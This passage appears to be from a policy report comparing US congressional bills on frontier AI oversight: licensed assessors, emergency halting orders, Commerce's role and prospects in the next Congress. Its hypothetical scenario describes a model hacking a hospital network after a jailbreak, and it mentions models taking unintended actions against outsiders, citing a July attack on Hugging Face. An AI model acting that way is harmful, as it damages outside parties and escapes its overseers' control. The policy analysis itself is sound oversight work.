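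The evidence that panels restore trust is weaker. Rose cites a claim by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that reforms including new ways to consult the public raised trust in government from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a new government and handled the start of the pandemic well during those years, which may explain some of the rise. A panel could damage trust if officials ignored its advice, so the agency should have to answer each recommendation in writing.

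Panels can't examine classified evidence about a particular model, but outside reviewers with security clearances can. The court that approves secret surveillance has had a similar arrangement since 2015, with a list of cleared outside lawyers it can ask to argue for privacy and civil liberties when nobody else represents the public. An AI agency could keep a list of cleared scientists and assign one to each difficult review, so that neither the developer nor the agency's leaders could pick a friendly reviewer.

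The reviewer should also settle disputes over what the public may read. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers could remove trade secrets and security details from their reports, but it names nobody to check what they remove. The Institute for Security and Technology's markup suggests filing a complete confidential version with a regulator and having someone rule on contested deletions. A reviewer with a security clearance could rule on those and on contested deletions from the agency's own summaries. If the reviewer disagreed with a decision to release a model, the agency would have to publish the disagreement and its reasons, even if the technical details stayed secret.

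## Comparing the bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, three bills before Congress would give the federal government clear legal power to stop a dangerous frontier model: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. They differ on who should test models and whether a developer needs permission before a release. Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Josh Gottheimer have separate plans that would give much of the job to a new federal authority or to the NSA.

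### Five proposals side by side

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though she says they are still talking, according to Hashim and colleagues.

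The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, released the MONITOR Act the same week. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company.

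The table's FRONTIER column follows the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), except where it mentions the revision. The SAFE and MONITOR columns follow Hashim and colleagues. The last two columns follow Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A dash marks a point that these accounts don't cover.

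| | FRONTIER | SAFE AI | MONITOR | Jayapal's charter framework | Gottheimer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New under secretary in Commerce; the secretary issues emergency orders | Commerce, through CAISI and the secretary | New regulator in Commerce | New National AI Charter Authority; Congress itself for the largest companies | Commerce writes the rules, the NSA reviews models |
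| Who is covered | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | — | — | Every "AI company"; Congress decides at $1 billion in value | "Covered foundation models" |
| Who tests | Licensed private organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Government testing facilities | The NSA |
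| Standard for blocking | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable danger, judged with government safety standards | No release without approval | High-risk systems must show they are safe | Release generally waits until the developer follows NSA recommendations |
| Emergency powers | 45-day provisional order, then renewable 90-day orders | Halting orders | — | — | — |
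| Appeal | Hearing in Commerce, then a federal court after a final order | — | — | — | — |
| Public participation | Comments on rules; redacted reports | — | — | Union and public-interest seats on company boards | — |
| Safeguards against political control | Written findings, expiry dates, notice to Congress | — | — | Charter fees; advice from state attorneys general | Review limited to 30 days, plus 30 |
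| State law | July text displaced laws on the same subjects; revision keeps stronger ones | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | — | — |
| Start | Emergency orders at once, rules in 180 days, safety plans in a year, licensed assessors later | Halting orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | — | — | — |

### What FRONTIER asks of each developer

The July bill sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. If the company also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending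 also needs continuous assessment by a licensed organization.

A company moves up a tier only if it crosses both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model was. If it used the model only for its own research, it would not have to publish a report, because that duty begins when outsiders get access. It would still have to report incidents, and the commerce secretary could order it to stop.

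The under secretary could not close this gap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that official could raise the thresholds by rule but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding, but the thresholds should also be able to move down as training becomes more efficient.

The bill treats a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected damage is $50 billion, which is less than its benefits, so the precautions would count as adequate. Most people would probably reject that gamble, especially if the developer's customers got the benefits and everyone else shared the danger. Two honest assessors could also disagree completely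 about such numbers. The Commerce Department would set the minimum contents of a developer's safety plan but would not limit how dangerous a model may be.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This is slightly too harsh, because the bill creates a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including an employee, can report a safety incident. But the bill does not stop a developer from firing an employee for making a report, and the channel does not cover violations that have not yet led to an incident.

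### How licensed assessors would work

Both FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organizations, which are private assessors licensed by the government. A member of Fathom, which promotes the idea, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the group developed it a decade ago. The July FRONTIER text details how such a system could work.

An organization would apply to the under secretary with a plan listing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would get developers to fix problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It would get a licence only if it was independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan was adequate. A very large developer would then hire a licensed organization and give it access to staff, systems and uncensored records, including records on models the developer uses only internally.

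The organization would report at least every six months to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before the under secretary saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the organization would have seven days to judge the answer. The developer would send the results to the under secretary and publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the original. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

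The bill requires the developer to "retain" its assessor, which in practice would mean choosing and paying it. Commerce would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and require assessors to disclose their funding. The lead assessor would certify that each report is free of such conflicts. For the ordinary yearly auditors, the bill also bans any financial interest between auditor and developer, and any pay that depends on the result. It does not apply these bans to the licensed assessors, although they make the more important judgement, so the under secretary would have to add them by rule.

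An assessor paid a fixed fee would still not be independent if it feared losing the contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's markup of OpenAI's blueprint counts roughly five frontier developers. If five assessors competed for them, each would have one client on average, and losing that client could put it out of business. The under secretary could remove most of this pressure by assigning assessors to developers and collecting the fees.

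The main threat to a lenient assessor is losing its licence. The under secretary would have to revoke it if models the assessor had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom likes this combination of competition and revocation because assessors could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation also praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. They are right that a test written into law would soon be out of date. But revocation may come only after a dangerous model is in use, and an assessor with one client has more reason to worry about losing that client than about losing its licence.

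Victims of a disaster could rarely sue the assessor, because the bill makes it immune unless they prove by clear and convincing evidence that its deliberate misconduct caused death or serious injury. A small testing firm could probably not buy insurance against billion-dollar claims without some protection, but the bill's immunity is broad enough that a merely careless assessor would face no damages.

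Government testers would have no client to please. The markup suggests that with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market. The SAFE draft takes this approach, but it would need funding. Ten evaluators in each of five companies, each paid $200,000 a year, would cost $10 million a year in salaries alone, which is CAISI's entire current budget.

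### One failed test under three bills

Developer A's new model breaks into a copy of a hospital network after a simple jailbreak. Developer B's model is about equally good at hacking, but it passed its review last month and is already on sale. Both companies are in FRONTIER's top tier.

Under the July FRONTIER text, A does not need approval to release its model, so a failed test does not automatically delay the release. A's assessor recommends fixes, and the reply and verdict reach the under secretary within a month. In the meantime, A can release the model unless its own published safety framework forbids that. A release that violated the framework would break the law, and A could face a fine of up to $1 million a day and a court order. So a company with a strict framework would have less freedom than one with a lax framework, though Commerce's minimum requirements might narrow the difference.

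If the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary can issue a provisional order at once. He must first give A a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent to wait. If A asks for a hearing two days later, he has 30 days to decide, and he can choose the hearing officer. A can normally go to court only after he issues a final order. The court then has ten days to set a timetable, so A could be off the market for six weeks before a judge sets one.

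That is more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline in June. A would have much stronger rights than Anthropic had, since the secretary would have to disclose his evidence and prove his case at the hearing. But he would be judging his own order, and if A didn't ask for a hearing, the provisional order could last 45 days. Final orders last 90 days, and he can renew them indefinitely if he makes a new finding each time.

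The July text does not require anyone to reassess B. B may have hired a different licensed assessor with an easier test, so the difference between the two results might reflect the assessors more than the models. The under secretary could order a new assessment of B, and should do so at once, using the attack that worked on A. If officials didn't, A could argue in court that its treatment was arbitrary, but only after a final order. Trahan's revision also relies on licensed assessors and sets no binding federal safety standard, so the case would probably proceed in much the same way.

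Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would already be working inside both companies and would test A's model before even A's own staff could use it. The models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block A's model if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. A would then have to fix it or withhold it. This design would make equal treatment easiest, because the same evaluators could repeat the attack on B's model that afternoon. However, Hashim and colleagues do not mention a deadline for the secretary's decision, and without one, A could wait for months while B kept selling.

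MONITOR would put A in the weakest position. A could not release its model until the Commerce regulator approved it, so officials could keep the model off the market by not deciding. While A fixed its safeguards and had them retested, B would keep its approval unless the regulator reopened its case. This makes sense if A's model really could shut down hospitals, since the public would not be exposed to it during the dispute, but it is much less fair if B's model has the same flaw and nobody checks.

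FRONTIER uses the same threshold for harm as Anthropic's October draft, but it lets the secretary act before a judge has ruled. The main difference is therefore whether a developer can sell its model while the court decides.

### Slowing development itself

Of the three main bills, only the SAFE draft directly addresses the speed of AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improved or how much the developer put into them, and could require meaningful human oversight. They think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

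A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because an inspector can count chips but cannot easily tell whether a model is 20 percent more capable than the last one. But developers would look for better training methods that needed fewer chips. Officials could also do more damage by misusing a growth limit than by blocking a release, since they could use the limit to keep a critic's company permanently behind. The rule should therefore apply to every developer above the same threshold.

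SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Hugging Face could probably have used such a law to claim compensation from OpenAI for its losses in the July attack. Liability would give developers a reason to monitor their models even when no inspector was checking.

The draft's greatest weakness is how late it would take effect. If the draft became law on 1 March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028, and by then developers might have released several more generations of models. FRONTIER's licensed assessors could start even later. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and two 90-day White House reviews could take up all of that time. If Commerce met the deadline and licensed the first assessor three months later, the largest developers would have until late November 2028 to hire one.

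### Why the bills choose Commerce

All three main bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department rather than in an independent commission. One good reason is that CAISI's evaluators already work there. A commission would also gain less independence than it once would have, because the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling probably lets the president dismiss its members. A president may also be more willing to sign a bill that gives new powers to his own cabinet.

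The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress split the two jobs because critics thought the agency put promotion ahead of safety. Commerce has a similar conflict, since it helps American companies sell abroad. It also shut down Anthropic's models with a private letter. A commission would at least start with members from both parties.

FRONTIER's drafting makes the regulator weaker than it needs to be. In the July text, the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, so the Senate never votes on the person who licenses the assessors. The secretary must consult that official before making the finding behind a final order, but can ignore the advice. The secretary must also attach a technical assessment to the finding, but only if he has already published methods for making one, which gives him a reason not to publish any. Congress could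 fix all of this in a few sentences without moving the office out of the Commerce Department.

Some of the bill's protections would work against any president. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders, and a developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to foreign military intelligence in his June letter, so a future secretary could claim to be acting for a different reason. State attorneys general could also enforce the reporting and assessment duties, which would help if a president went easy on a friend's company, but the Justice Department could pause a state's case by filing its own.

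Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the only plan here for a separate federal authority, but it is a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill. The authority would charter AI companies worth less than $1 billion, manage federal testing and be funded by charter fees. Companies would need a new approval every ten years. They could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both. This ownership rule would address the market power of companies that sell computing power to their rivals, an issue the three main bills do not cover.

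Jayapal's plan would require Congress to approve the larger companies. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. Each large developer would therefore need the president's signature, or enough votes in Congress to override a veto, before it could operate. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the national bank's charter in 1832. The plan could give a hostile president more power over a developer than any of the Commerce bills would, and it would encourage every company to lobby all 535 members of Congress for approval. Even a start-up could need an act of Congress if a single fundraising round made it large enough.

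The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the review to the NSA and leave the regulations to Commerce. Separating the two jobs would partly answer the complaint that under the June order one official both sets the standard and judges who meets it. Gottheimer also has a point that outside testers lack the security clearances to replace the government. But a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline, and the public would probably learn little from a review by an intelligence agency. It would be better for the NSA to work with a civilian regulator than to replace one.

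### What could pass

The current bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A vote this year looks unlikely because his partnership with Trahan is uncertain and only weeks remain.

The next Congress will be much friendlier to regulation. Lau and colleagues give Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks winning those four votes is probably achievable, partly because Republicans such as Josh Hawley already want action.

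President Trump is the bigger obstacle. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* notes that he has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in a full House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could win that many votes at the present level of concern.

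Democrats disagree about the details and about which committee should write the bill. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee as its senior Democrat, published her own principles in October, including a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams.

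State law is the most obvious subject for a bargain with Republicans. LawAI says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed, so her revision removes a provision he badly wanted. Restoring preemption would lose other support. A letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) set out a coalition's minimum demands for a federal law: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. FRONTIER's revision falls short of the first demand even without preemption. But none of the state laws that the July bill would have displaced lets an official block a model's release, so a federal power to do so might be worth some concessions.

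The White House is also trying to show that a statute is unnecessary. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If the developers comply, Trump can say the voluntary system works. Democrats can reply that a legal duty would then add little burden, and that without it a company could drop its auditor after the first bad report.

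A narrower law has a better chance in 2027. Wiblin thinks there may be large majorities in both parties for whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and emergency shutdown mechanisms, and he suggests attaching these measures to must-pass bills. Trump could veto such a bill, but he would have to justify holding up defence or government funding to block the measures. Licensing and government testing would be harder to attach because they need more money and more Republican votes. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Republicans who oppose even the narrower measures may therefore have to defend that choice in 2028.
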